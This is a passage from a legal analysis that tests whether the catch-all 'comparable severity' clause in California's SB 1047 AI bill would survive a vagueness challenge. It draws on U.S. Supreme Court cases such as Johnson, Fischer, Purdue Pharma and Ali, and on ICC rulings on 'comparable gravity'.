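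The history also favors the state. Thomas (2015), in *Johnson v. United States*, recounts that courts once dealt with vague criminal laws by reading them narrowly. When an English statute imposed death for stealing "sheep, or other cattle", judges applied it only to sheep, and Parliament then added bulls, cows, oxen and several other animals by name. The Supreme Court first struck down a law for vagueness in 1914, and over the next two decades it often struck down business regulations on that ground. According to Thomas, challenges to such regulations largely stopped succeeding after the late 1930s.

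He mentions a safety rule close to what the AI bills require. A federal regulation told drivers carrying dangerous chemicals to avoid crowded streets and tunnels "so far as practicable". One company sent a truck loaded with carbon disulfide, a highly flammable liquid, through the Holland Tunnel to New York, where it exploded and injured about 60 people. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), the Court upheld the regulation even though it carried criminal penalties. Prosecutors had to show that the company knew of a safer practicable route or had deliberately neglected to look for one. The company had to judge the danger before the truck set out, but for a particular cargo and road.

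The looser civil test has limits. Although deportation is formally civil, four justices in *Dimaya* applied the strict criminal standard because deportation's consequences are so grave. Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, wrote that civil laws in general should have to meet that standard. A developer facing SB 1047's multimillion-dollar penalties could argue that the strict standard should apply to fines that large, but most courts would probably disagree, since a fine on a company is not comparable to expulsion from the country. The developer might have a stronger argument that a ban on releasing a model restricts speech, particularly if it wanted to publish the model openly, but whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled.

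SB 1047 also lacked an official who could tell businesses what the law covered, which was one of the features that helped the village. Massachusetts S.37 would have given that role to the attorney general.

### Where the comparison with AI laws fails

No AI bill uses the categorical approach, and this is the difference that most helps the state. If a model contributed to a disaster, a court would look at that disaster and would not need a theory of the "ordinary" AI accident. It could count the dead, hear from engineers about what the model did, and have accountants estimate the damage. The court would be applying a qualitative standard to real events, and the Supreme Court said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that call for this.

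The numbers in the bills also reduce the second uncertainty. Nobody could say how dangerous a burglary had to be, but under SB 1047 a judge could see that an unlisted harm costing $2 billion was well above the $500 million figure. The figure helps less with loss of life, because the bill never defined "mass casualties", and hardly at all with harms not measured in deaths or dollars, such as the permanent loss of a country's land records. For those harms, a judge would have to decide both how to measure the harm and how much of it was enough. These are close to the two questions that led the Supreme Court to strike down the clause in *Johnson*.

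### Where it holds: judging a model before release

SB 1047's main duties, however, applied before any disaster. If a developer's staff noticed that an unreleased model was good at coordinating small drones, they might wonder whether they had to guard against an attack with ordinary explosives. They would have to imagine who might attempt one, how much the model would add to what the attackers could do without it, and how many people would die. Then they would have to decide whether that many deaths was comparable to mass casualties. Imagining the attack and its death toll resembles picturing how an ordinary burglary unfolds, and deciding whether the deaths are comparable resembles deciding how much risk is "serious".

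A lawsuit could still have depended on this imagined harm, because the state could have sued over a missing test after a much smaller accident, or to prevent a release. The developer's failure to test would be real, but the catastrophe it should have tested for might never have happened. The state's argument about real events therefore works fully only when that catastrophe has occurred.

Even so, the need to forecast probably would not make the clause void on its own. Developers have to forecast the listed harms too, since nobody knows before release whether a model will help someone make nerve gas. The company in *Boyce* also had to make a forecast. If uncertainty about the future were enough to void a law, the closed list in SB 53 would be unconstitutional, and so would much of negligence law.

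In *United States v. Williams* (2008), a child pornography case, the Supreme Court said that a law is not vague merely because a fact is hard to prove, but it may be vague if nobody can tell which fact matters. How well a model coordinates drones is a fact that is hard to prove, and experiments can make it clearer. No experiment could have shown what an ordinary case of witness tampering was, because the ordinary case was a legal invention. Nor can a developer determine by experiment whether losing the land records is comparable to mass casualties, and the catch-all clause adds vagueness by requiring that comparison.

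A developer would therefore have a better chance of showing that the clause was too vague as applied to one unusual harm than of having a court strike it down entirely. An early challenge to the whole clause would be especially difficult, because Scalia relied on nine years of failed attempts to apply the Armed Career Criminal Act and a new AI law would have no such record. Gun sentencing produces a steady supply of cases, but AI catastrophes will hopefully be rare, so a similar record might take decades to develop. Developers would also wait longer for precedents that clarified what the clause meant.

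A court with serious doubts about a law's constitutionality would probably try a narrow reading first, since judges generally prefer interpretations that uphold the law. For SB 1047, the court would most likely have used some form of severity-and-kind reading, although such a reading may not last if its central feature is not in the text, as *Begay* showed. The words "public safety and security" would have given a California court a firmer basis than Breyer had.

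If the court struck the clause down anyway, the rest of the definition would probably survive. *Johnson* left burglary, arson, extortion and explosives crimes in the Act's definition, and an AI law would likewise keep its listed harms. Developers would then be subject to a closed list of harms, which is what legislators in California, New York and Illinois chose.

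## Fischer and Purdue Pharma: how the Supreme Court narrows a final clause

A court can use *ejusdem generis* to narrow a catch-all clause instead of striking it down. The U.S. Supreme Court did this to two federal clauses on consecutive days in June 2024, in a bankruptcy case and a criminal case. Neither decision would have bound a California court interpreting SB 1047, because the California Supreme Court has final authority over state law, but lawyers on both sides would have cited them.

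### Fischer: obstruction limited to evidence

Joseph Fischer allegedly joined the crowd that broke into the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and delayed Congress's certification of the presidential election. He wrote on Facebook that he had "pushed police back about 25 feet". Prosecutors charged him with assaulting officers, disorderly conduct and other crimes that carry at most eight years in prison. They also charged him with obstructing an official proceeding, which carries up to 20 years.

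The obstruction law has two clauses. The evidence clause punishes anyone who corruptly "alters, destroys, mutilates, or conceals a record, document, or other object" to keep it from being used in an official proceeding. The catch-all clause punishes anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding". Read literally, the catch-all clause covers a riot that forces Congress to stop work.

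Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, rejected that reading in *Fischer v. United States* (2024). He held that the catch-all clause covers only conduct that impairs the availability or integrity of things used in the proceeding, such as documents or testimony. He illustrated this with a zoo sign telling visitors not to "pet, feed, yell or throw objects at the animals, or otherwise disturb them". A visitor who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it but does not break the rule, because the named acts all involve direct interaction with the animals.

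His main argument was that if the catch-all clause covered every kind of obstruction, Congress had no reason to write the detailed evidence clause, and much of the surrounding law would be unnecessary too. The same section of the criminal code describes nearly two dozen ways of committing obstruction, each with its own penalty. Harassing a witness into staying away carries at most three years in prison, but on the government's reading, prosecutors could usually have charged it under the catch-all clause and asked for 20 years.

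Roberts also relied on the law's history. Congress passed it after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron revealed that federal law punished people who persuaded others to shred documents but not people who shredded documents themselves. He thought it unlikely that Congress had created a general crime of obstruction while closing that loophole.

The narrower clause still covers some conduct that the evidence clause misses, such as forging a document or tampering with testimony. Roberts described this as filling "inadvertent gaps". The drone attack on a stadium would probably fall into such a gap in SB 1047's list.

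Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence bears most directly on a clause about "comparable severity". Roberts imagined a football rule against pulling a facemask to injure a player, "or otherwise attack, assault, or harm any player", and concluded that insults would not break it. Jackson added that the rule would not cover shooting or poisoning a player, since its drafters would expect someone to call the police, not a referee. This suggests that the clause covers only harms between a minimum and a maximum severity.

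A developer could try to use Jackson's argument to exclude a disaster far worse than any on California's list, but the argument would almost certainly fail. The football league can leave murder to the criminal courts, but SB 1047's drafters had no reason to leave the worst AI disasters to someone else. The listed harms also have no upper limit, since a million deaths would still count as mass casualties.

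### Barrett's answer

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought the case was straightforward. She argued that forcing Congress to suspend a proceeding obstructs it, and that "otherwise" means "by other means". She borrowed from Scalia's opinion in *Begay*, the drunk-driving case, to argue that the listed and unlisted crimes need to be alike only in the respect named after "otherwise", which here was obstructing a proceeding.

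She also denied that *ejusdem generis* applied. The canon applies to phrases such as "dogs, cats, horses, cattle, and other animals", she wrote, but these were two separate prohibitions with different verbs and objects. She offered her own football rule, which suspends any player who punches, chokes or kicks an opponent to remove him from the game, or who "otherwise interrupts, hinders, or interferes with the game". Players who storm the field just before a kick plainly break that rule, even if they never touch an opponent.

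Barrett then criticized the shared feature. Roberts sometimes described it as impairing records, documents and objects, and sometimes extended it to "other things", including testimony. The narrower version would leave the catch-all clause almost nothing to cover, and the broader one relied on words Congress had not used. She took this uncertainty as a sign that Congress never meant the evidence clause to limit the catch-all clause. She added that Roberts's reading made the evidence clause redundant as well, because Congress could simply have banned impairing evidence.

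Barrett's point about the law's structure would not help California much, because SB 1047's catch-all clause is the last of four parallel items. The argument she borrowed from Scalia would help more, because the clause specifies severity as the way the harms must be alike. But she also thought the clause in *Begay* needed some limit, because "serious potential risk" was so open-ended. A developer could say the same of "comparable severity", although the $500 million figure weakens the comparison.

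### Purdue Pharma: bankruptcy plans limited to the debtor

Purdue Pharma made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Its owners, the Sackler family, took about $11 billion out of the company between 2008 and 2016, as they came to expect lawsuits over the drug would reach them. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and the family eventually offered to pay $5.5 billion to $6 billion toward its reorganization. In return, the Sacklers, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, wanted the bankruptcy court to end the opioid lawsuits against them, including fraud suits and suits by victims who had not agreed to the deal.

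The bankruptcy code lists what a reorganization plan may do: change creditors' rights, keep or end contracts and leases, settle or pursue the company's own legal claims, sell its property, and include "any other appropriate provision" that is not inconsistent with the code. Supporters of Purdue's plan argued that this catch-all clause let a judge approve the release, because nothing in the code expressly prohibited it.

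The Supreme Court rejected that argument 5–4 in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L. P.* (2024). Justice Neil Gorsuch found an "obvious link" among the five paragraphs before the catch-all clause, which all concern the debtor, meaning the bankrupt company, and its rights, responsibilities and relationship with its creditors. He wrote that canceling the victims' claims against somebody else was a "radically different" power. He cited the 1931 decision on stolen airplanes as an example of the same principle.

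Gorsuch drew support from the words "other" and "appropriate". He reasoned that what is appropriate depends on context, and that "other" means the context comes from the preceding paragraphs. SB 1047's clause also begins with "other" and refers expressly to the listed harms, so a developer could make a similar argument. The state could reply that SB 1047 requires a new harm to resemble the listed ones only in severity, whereas "appropriate" did not specify how a new provision had to resemble the listed ones.

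The rest of the bankruptcy code also counted against the Sacklers. A debtor normally has to give up almost all its assets to escape its debts, and even then usually remains liable for fraud. The Sacklers would have been released even from fraud claims without giving up almost all their assets. Asbestos cases were the only ones in which Congress had expressly let courts block claims against third parties without the claimants' consent.

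In both cases, the majority objected that a broad catch-all clause would let people avoid limits Congress had set elsewhere, such as the three-year maximum for harassing a witness or the rule on fraud debts. A developer could raise the same objection about the extortionist's attack on the dam, which falls just outside SB 1047's cyberattack item.

### Kavanaugh's alternative feature

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor and Kagan, did not dispute that *ejusdem generis* applied. He argued that Gorsuch had chosen the wrong feature and that "concerns the debtor" was vague enough to cover the release anyway. The release applied only to claims in which Purdue's own conduct was legally relevant. Purdue had also agreed to cover the Sacklers' liability, so a successful suit against them could drain money from the company.

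Kavanaugh also argued that Gorsuch had described the list inaccurately, because one of the listed powers lets a plan settle the company's claims against outsiders. Purdue had claims worth $11 billion against the Sacklers over the money they had taken out of the company. Settling those claims also stopped creditors from pursuing them on the company's behalf, whether or not the creditors agreed. Gorsuch answered that Purdue owned these claims but not the victims' claims.

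Kavanaugh also pointed out that bankruptcy courts regularly approve releases of outsiders when the victims consent. The code does not mention such releases, so he reasoned that only the catch-all clause could authorize them, which would mean the clause already covers claims by one outsider against another. The majority said its decision did not call consensual releases into question, but did not identify what in the code authorized them.

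His broader objection was that courts must use a statute's "evident purpose" to find the common thread, for which he cited Scalia and Garner's *Reading Law*. He thought the purpose here was to preserve the company's assets and divide them fairly among creditors. Without a release, each victim would have a reason to sue the Sacklers before the others did, and one large judgment could leave nothing for anyone else. The listed powers help prevent that race, and so would the release.

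Gorsuch replied that no statute pursues one policy at all costs. In his view, the listed powers showed how far Congress had gone in solving such problems. A Hoover Institution commentary called his treatment of the canon sketchy and argued for setting it aside and asking whether the release made bankruptcy more effective.

### One list, several features

Gorsuch and Kavanaugh described the same five paragraphs at different levels of generality. Gorsuch focused on whose rights the paragraphs affect, and Kavanaugh on what the powers are for. The canon requires a judge to find a shared feature but doesn't specify how general it should be. The catch-all clause adds little if the feature is very specific and excludes almost nothing if it is very general. In both Fischer and Purdue, the choice of feature largely determined the result.

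| Case | Possible shared feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Fischer* | Tampering with records and physical objects | Covers neither the riot nor false testimony |
| *Fischer* | Impairing evidence of any kind (majority) | Covers false testimony but not the riot |
| *Fischer* | Obstructing a proceeding (dissent) | Covers both |
| *Purdue* | Adjusting the debtor's own rights and debts (majority) | Does not allow the release |
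| *Purdue* | Preserving assets and dividing them fairly (dissent) | Allows the release |

The justices' votes are little help in predicting the choice. Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Jackson favored the narrow reading in both cases, and Sotomayor and Kagan favored the broad one. Roberts and Kavanaugh read the obstruction law narrowly and the bankruptcy code broadly, and Barrett did the opposite, although the decisions came only a day apart. These groups do not follow the Court's usual ideological divisions.

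### When general words stay general

The Court does not always narrow a catch-all clause. Abdus-Shahid Ali, a federal prisoner, left two duffle bags for staff to ship when he moved from a prison in Atlanta to one in Kentucky. Several things were missing when the bags arrived, including two copies of the Qur'an and a prayer rug. Ali valued the missing items at $177 and sued.

Federal law generally lets people sue the government over wrongs by its employees, but not over property detained by "any officer of customs or excise or any other law enforcement officer". In *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), Ali argued that the final words covered only officers enforcing customs or excise laws. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4, with Justice Clarence Thomas writing that they covered law enforcement officers of every kind, including prison staff.

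Thomas began with the word "any", which appears twice in the phrase. He cited two earlier Supreme Court decisions that had given "any other" its full breadth. In one, the law said that a sentence for using a gun in a federal drug crime could not run at the same time as "any other term of imprisonment", and the Court held that this included state sentences.

He also thought *ejusdem generis* did not suit the provision, which joined one specific category and one general category with "or" instead of listing specific items before a general term. He could not see what attribute of customs and excise officers was supposed to limit the general words. Congress could have added "acting in a customs or excise capacity", he wrote, if it had wanted such a limit. Congress had also amended the law in 2000 to allow some suits over property seized under any federal forfeiture law. That amendment made much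 more sense if the exception had previously protected all kinds of officers.

Justice Anthony Kennedy replied in dissent that the canon does not require a long list. He easily found a shared feature, the work of revenue officers, such as enforcing tax laws and searching goods at the border. Justice Stephen Breyer stressed that context limits the word "any". As the ABA Journal reported, he wrote that when he tells his wife "There isn't any butter", he means in their refrigerator, not in the whole town. Federal appeals courts had also split, with six taking the broad view and five the narrow one.

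The word "any" cannot by itself explain the result in *Ali*, because the catch-all clause in *Purdue* also used it. But in *Purdue*, the judges could look for a common feature in the bankruptcy code's five preceding paragraphs, and the word "appropriate" gave them a reason to do so. The general words in *Ali* had no such qualifier, and the later amendment supported the broad reading.

SB 1047 is closer to the bankruptcy code, since both have several listed items and a qualified final clause. California could still use Thomas's argument that the listed items have no apparent common attribute. It could also quote a 2009 opinion in which Scalia wrote that a catch-all clause exists to cover "known unknowns". Dissenting justices cited that opinion in both 2024 cases. But a developer could accept Scalia's description and argue that the clause covers only unknown harms of the same kind as the listed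 ones.

### Flowers Foods and delivery drivers

In May 2026 the Court returned to another catch-all clause, this one in the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. Under the Act, most agreements to settle disputes through private arbitration are enforceable, but it exempts the employment contracts of seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". In 2001 the Court used *ejusdem generis* to limit the exemption to transportation workers. *Bissonnette v. LePage Bakeries Park St., LLC* recounts that the Court identified transportation work as the "linkage" between seamen and railroad employees.

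Angelo Brock picked up Flowers Foods' baked goods from a warehouse in Colorado and delivered them to stores there. The goods came from bakeries elsewhere, but he never crossed a state line for the job. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Say ‘Last Mile’ Drivers Exempt From Arbitration* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court unanimously let him take his dispute with the company to court.

Brock's lawyers relied partly on the list, arguing in Gupta Wessler's *Respondent Brief* (2026) that the named categories of seamen and railroad employees confirmed that local delivery drivers were exempt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies Federal Arbitration Act Exemption for Transportation Workers* (2026), Gorsuch's opinion focused on what "engaged in interstate commerce" meant when Congress passed the act. He imagined three drivers taking turns to deliver one load,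 with the second carrying it ten feet across a state border. All three play a direct and necessary part in the interstate delivery, although only the second crosses the border.

*Flowers Foods* leaves the Court's general approach unchanged. The justices kept the limit to transportation workers but declined to require that a worker cross a border or handle a vehicle that does. In *Bissonnette*, they had also declined to require that the worker's employer be in the transportation industry. Both decisions would help the state answer a developer who argued that an unlisted harm must share several features with the listed ones.

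The series also shows how much can remain unclear after a court chooses a feature. *Flowers Foods* was the Court's fourth decision on the exemption in a decade, though one of the four concerned the phrase "contracts of employment" rather than the catch-all words. The Congressional Research Service expects more difficult cases about workers who stay within one state. If a California court limited SB 1047's clause to criminal conduct, later courts might have to decide whether the user had to commit the crime or whether something the model did on its own could count.

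### Features of California's list

A court could describe the feature shared by SB 1047's three listed harms in at least five ways. The table applies each description to the stadium attack, the hospital malfunction and the radiological bomb in the port. It covers only the shared feature, so a court might still exclude a harm for another reason.

| Possible shared feature | Fit with the listed harms | Lets in | Keeps out |
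|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Partial, since $500 million of damage is enough in (B) and (C) | Stadium attack, hospital malfunction | Port bomb |
| Hostile use by people | Partial, since (C) covers a model acting with limited human oversight | Stadium attack, port bomb | Hospital malfunction |
| Criminality | Good, since weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks usually involve crimes and (C) requires criminal conduct | Stadium attack, port bomb | Hospital malfunction |
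| Attack on infrastructure | Poor, since only (B) requires one | Port bomb, physical sabotage of a power grid | Stadium attack, hospital malfunction |
| Sheer scale | Good, since every listed harm is very large | Stadium attack, hospital malfunction, and the port bomb if it is costly enough | Smaller harms |

A court would probably reject a proposed common link if one of the listed harms lacks it. In Purdue, Gorsuch relied on a link that he said all five paragraphs shared, and Kavanaugh tried to rebut him by finding exceptions. This reasoning counts against mass death, hostile use and attacks on infrastructure as the common link, and leaves criminality and scale as the strongest candidates.

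In the hospital case, a judge following Gorsuch would ask what each listed item concerns and probably exclude the malfunction, while a judge following Kavanaugh would start from the bill's purpose, as Breyer did with the gun law in *Begay*, and probably include it. Kavanaugh lost by one vote in *Purdue*, but his method would have a better chance with SB 1047 because the catch-all clause makes severity the basis for comparison.

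## The International Criminal Court: judging "comparable gravity" case by case

The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains a catch-all clause that mentions severity, unlike those in *Fischer* and *Purdue*. The ICC tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Article 7 of the statute lists acts that are crimes against humanity when someone knowingly commits them as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Item (g) names rape, sexual slavery, enforced prostitution, forced pregnancy and enforced sterilization, then adds "any other form of sexual violence of comparable gravity". The last item, (k), covers "other inhumane acts of a similar character" that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury.

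### Gravity and character

A companion document, the ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, lists what a prosecutor must prove for each crime. For the clause in (g), this includes an act of a sexual nature, some form of coercion, and gravity comparable to the other offenses in (g). For (k), the act must be similar in character to any other act in the whole article, which also names murder, enslavement and torture. A footnote defines "character" as "the nature and gravity of the act".

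"Similar character" therefore requires an act to be similar in both kind and seriousness, while "comparable gravity" requires only similar seriousness. California could have cited this contrast to support a severity-only reading of SB 1047, because the treaty's drafters evidently used a broader word when they wanted both. But the drafters did not need to require a similar kind of act in (g), because that clause already names a kind, sexual violence. SB 1047's clause also names a kind, although a much broader one.

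| | Article 7(1)(g) | Article 7(1)(k) | SB 1047, item (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of act or harm | Sexual violence | Inhumane acts | Grave harms to public safety and security |
| Required likeness | Gravity | Character, meaning nature and gravity | Severity |
| Compared with | The other crimes in (g) | Any other act in article 7(1) | The harms in (A) to (C) |
| Separate test of the effect on victims | None | Great suffering or serious injury | None |

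Neither the treaty nor the *Elements* ranks the listed crimes, so it is unclear which of them sets the minimum. An act could be less grave than rape but about as grave as enforced prostitution. Under (k), the words "any other act" suggest that resembling one listed act is enough. Under (g), "the other offences" could refer to the least grave of them or to the group as a whole.

The prosecutor only has to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the act comparably grave, not that the defendant considered it so. Under a similar rule, a developer that knew what its model could do could not escape liability by showing that its staff had sincerely thought the resulting harm less severe than the listed ones.

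Under Article 22(2) of the treaty, judges must construe the definition of a crime strictly and may not extend it by analogy. If a definition is ambiguous, they must favor the accused, much as American courts do under the rule of lenity. This rule is in tension with a clause that requires judges to compare one act with others. One way to reconcile them is to treat the comparison as part of the definition, so that judges who make it are applying the definition rather than extending it. The rule would still be a reason to decide a close case for the defendant.

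### Forced undressing in the Central African Republic

In October 2002, a militia led by the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba entered the Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup. The ICC's prosecutor alleged that Bemba's men murdered, raped and looted, and that they ordered people to undress in public to humiliate them. He charged the forced undressing as another form of sexual violence under (g).

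In the ICC's *Decision on the Prosecutor's Application for a Warrant of Arrest* (2008), the judges accepted the charges of murder, rape and torture but rejected the charge based on the undressing. Their reasoning takes up one short paragraph. They noted that the clause requires gravity comparable to the other crimes in (g) and said that, in their opinion, the alleged facts did not meet that requirement. They compared the undressing with the listed crimes as a group, and did not say which crime set the standard or whether the missing element was physical contact, lasting injury or something else.

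The judges did accept a separate war-crime charge of outrages upon personal dignity, and they cited every page of evidence from the undressing charge again for that one. They may have thought the undressing belonged under the dignity charge, especially since they had criticized the prosecutor earlier in the decision for presenting the same facts under several headings, but they did not give that as a reason.

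Ten years earlier, in *Prosecutor v. Akayesu* (1998), the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda had treated similar conduct differently. It held that forcing a student to undress and do gymnastics naked before a crowd was sexual violence, and it convicted the local mayor of "other inhumane acts" partly for forced undressing. The tribunal's statute did not contain the words "comparable gravity", so the two rulings do not strictly conflict, but the ICC's judges did not explain why the result should differ.

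The reasoning is short partly because the judges were deciding whether to order an arrest and had heard only from the prosecutor. But a lawyer can learn from the decision only that this act, on this evidence, was not grave enough. It gives no way to predict the result if soldiers kept people naked for days or threatened to kill anyone who refused.

### Circumcision and amputation in Kenya

After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, members of a criminal organization called the Mungiki attacked supposed opposition supporters in the towns of Nakuru and Naivasha. They forcibly circumcised men of the Luo ethnic group, sometimes with machetes or broken bottles, and cut off some victims' penises. The prosecutor charged Francis Muthaura, a senior government official, and Uhuru Kenyatta, a leading politician, over the attacks. The prosecutor described the mutilations as sexual violence intended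 to destroy the victims' masculinity.

In deciding whether the case should go to trial, the ICC (2012) held that these acts were not sexual violence under (g). The judges wrote that violence against a body part associated with sexuality is not always sexual, and that whether it is depends on the facts. In their view, the evidence pointed to ethnic prejudice and a wish to show one group's cultural superiority over another. They therefore did not rule on comparable gravity.

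This reasoning is open to doubt, because an attack can be both ethnic and sexual. The same judges found enough evidence of rape in Nakuru, relying partly on a report that the attackers had repeated a political slogan during a rape. The political motive did not matter there because rape is a named crime, but the judges treated motive as a reason to exclude an unlisted act.

The crimes already on the list also complicate the ruling. Under the *Elements*, enforced sterilization means depriving someone of reproductive capacity without consent or medical justification, and the prosecutor does not have to prove a sexual act. If the judges had looked for a feature shared by the listed crimes, as an American court applying *ejusdem generis* would, they might have chosen control over people's sexual and reproductive lives. Penile amputation would fit that fairly well. The words "sexual violence" made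 the clause narrower than the list before it, just as "public safety and security" could keep SB 1047's clause from covering a huge theft from a few investors.

The judges then considered the mutilations under (k). They called it a residual category and said that a prosecutor may not use it for conduct that fits another listed crime. They also warned against using it to "expand uncritically" the scope of crimes against humanity. They reached three results:

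- The mutilations and other severe injuries qualified, because they caused great suffering and were similar in character to the article's other acts.
- Killing and mutilating people in front of their relatives also qualified, because it caused serious mental suffering and was comparable in "nature and gravity" to the other acts.
- Burning and wrecking homes and businesses did not qualify, because the prosecutor had not shown what mental suffering the loss of property caused, or how intense it was.

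The judges described the evidence of suffering in some detail, including a witness's account of a boy who had become rigid and withdrawn after attackers beheaded his father. They did not say which listed act they were using for comparison, or explain how the conduct resembled it. The destruction of property failed the separate test of harm, so they did not have to decide whether its character was similar. The harm test accounts for much of the difference between the three results, and SB 1047's clause has no equivalent.

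According to Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice (2013), an advocacy group that monitors the court, the judges had already reclassified the mutilations from sexual violence to other inhumane acts when they first summoned the suspects. The rulings were never tested at a full trial. The ICC's *Kenyatta Case* records that the prosecutor withdrew the charges against Muthaura in March 2013 and that the proceedings against Kenyatta ended two years later.

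### Forced marriage in Uganda

The court gave fuller reasons in the case of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that had abducted him as a child. The group also abducted women and girls and assigned them to its fighters as "wives". *Ongwen at the International Criminal Court* (Kirabira, 2021) reports that the trial judges convicted Ongwen on 61 of 70 counts in February 2021. One of the crimes was forced marriage, which the treaty does not mention. The prosecutor had charged it under (k).

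On appeal, Ongwen's lawyers argued that the court had no jurisdiction over a crime that its treaty did not name, and that sexual slavery already covered the conduct. The appeals judges rejected both arguments in December 2022. According to Kenny (2024), in *Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen*, they first limited the clause to acts similar in character and gravity to other crimes against humanity. They held that the clause, limited in this way, was consistent with human rights law and did not violate the principle that nobody may be punished for something that was not a crime at the time.

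Next, the judges found that forced marriage was distinctive because its central element was the imposition of a marital relationship, with or without a ceremony, which took away the victim's freedom to choose a partner. They concluded that the resulting harms were similar to those of other crimes against humanity but that no other crime fully captured them. Elsewhere in the judgment, they explained that forced marriage, sexual slavery, rape and forced pregnancy have different legal elements and protect different interests.

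The judges thus compared forced marriage with the listed crimes to establish that it was similar enough to qualify but different enough to need its own label. An American court would have to make much the same comparison to satisfy the rule against surplusage, since a catch-all clause is useful only for harms the list does not already cover.

The appeals judges could also rely on earlier decisions, including a 2008 ruling by an international court for Sierra Leone that forced marriage could be an inhumane act. But Ongwen committed his crimes between July 2002 and December 2005, before that ruling. He had notice that international law condemned forced marriage, but no court had yet held that a clause like (k) covered it. A developer could complain about similar uncertainty under SB 1047, probably with more justification, since no body of human rights law identifies which technological disasters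 are comparable to a mass-casualty attack.

Ongwen would have gone to prison even without the clause. The ICC's summary of the appeal judgment (2022) lists rape, torture, enslavement, sexual slavery and forced pregnancy among his other crimes, and he received a single joint sentence of 25 years. In his case, the clause mainly allowed the court to recognize a harm that the named crimes only partly described.

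### Criticism of the gravity test

Critics have objected to both the clause on sexual violence and how judges have applied it. Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice's *Sexual Violence (Un)Defined* complains that the treaty neither adequately defines sexual violence nor gives examples of other acts the clause might cover. *Reflection*, a chapter in a project that rewrites the court's decisions from a feminist perspective, presents David Eichert's alternative version of the Bemba ruling and points out that the civilians forced to undress included men.

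In 2019 civil society groups coordinated by Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice published the Hague Principles on Sexual Violence, which explain what can make an act sexual. They list many examples, including forced undressing and injuries to sexual body parts, which judges had excluded in the Central African and Kenyan cases respectively. The principles do not bind the court. They would also help more with the Kenyan question, whether an act is sexual, than with the Central African one, whether it is grave enough, because a judge could accept that forced undressing is sexual violence and still find it less grave than rape.

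The gravity requirement could also be dropped. Diplomats are considering a new treaty on crimes against humanity, and the draft repeats the ICC's wording. Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice's *Reproductive Autonomy Expert Brief* (2023) proposes that the clause cover "any other form of sexual or reproductive violence". The proposed text omits "of comparable gravity", but this may not be deliberate, because the brief presents its change as an addition. Adding reproductive violence would bring the clause closer to the crimes already on the list, such as forced pregnancy and enforced sterilization.

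Removing the gravity requirement would be less risky in this treaty than in an AI law, because prosecutors would still have to prove a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which excludes isolated crimes. Without the words "of comparable severity", SB 1047's clause would have covered any "other grave harms to public safety and security", and its only limit on severity would have been the word "grave".

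### The case for keeping a residual clause

Supporters of residual clauses argue that no drafter can list every atrocity in advance. A brief in the Ongwen appeal, which the ICC (2021) published, argues that the drafters deliberately left the category of other inhumane acts open. It cites other courts that had applied the category to beatings, enforced disappearance, psychological abuse and confinement in inhumane conditions. Kenny considers the Ongwen judgment important because it confirmed that the category can cover serious conduct the treaty does not name.

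The cases support this argument for (k) much more than for (g). Clause (k) covered forced marriage, the mutilations in Kenya and the killings in front of relatives. Clause (g), on comparable gravity, covered nothing in the Central African and Kenyan cases, even though its wording is closer to SB 1047's. Three cases are too few to show that a test of gravity alone is unworkable, particularly since the Kenyan judges never applied it. But the Ongwen judges gave the clearest explanation, and their clause required them to consider the nature of the act as well as its gravity.

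### How far the comparison goes

The ICC's decisions have no authority over an American court interpreting a state statute. They come from criminal cases, where the rule of strict construction led the judges toward narrow readings. SB 1047 carried civil penalties and required courts to construe it liberally, so a California judge would have had less reason to reject a borderline harm. Ongwen's conviction supports the state more strongly because the court accepted a crime not named in its statute, despite the strict rule.

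Under article 21(2), the ICC "may" follow its earlier decisions but does not have to, whereas California's trial courts must follow the state's appellate courts. In California, an unexplained ruling like the one on forced undressing would therefore be less likely to leave the law unsettled once a higher court had decided the point.

The two laws also measure the severity of different things. ICC judges consider the scale of the violence mainly when deciding whether there was a widespread or systematic attack, and then apply the gravity clause to a particular form of sexual violence. Under SB 1047's clause, a judge would assess the harm as a whole, including how many people it killed and how much it cost. The $500 million figure in SB 1047 gives judges a reference point that the treaty lacks. But for harms not measured in deaths or dollars, such as the lost land records, a judge would be in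 much the same position as the judges who considered the forced undressing.

Finally, the ICC's judges assessed events that had already happened. They could read medical records and witnesses' accounts of how the survivors had changed, and they rejected the claim about destroyed homes because it lacked such evidence. A developer deciding which dangers to test for before releasing a model would have to make the comparison without evidence from victims.

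## Do drafters and ordinary readers treat lists as the courts assume?

*Ejusdem generis* makes a catch-all clause more predictable only if drafters write lists with the rule in mind, or if readers limit general words to things like the listed items without being told to. Judges who apply the rule usually assume one or the other. Since 2013, researchers have tested both assumptions with surveys and experiments, though apparently never on an AI bill.

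### What congressional staff know about the rules

Members of Congress leave drafting statutes to their staff. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Gluck and Bressman interviewed 137 of these staff over five months in 2011 and 2012, using a list of 171 questions. About nine in ten were lawyers. They worked for 26 committees or for the professional drafting offices of the House and Senate. Of the 137, 54 were Democrats, 52 were Republicans and 31 were nonpartisan.

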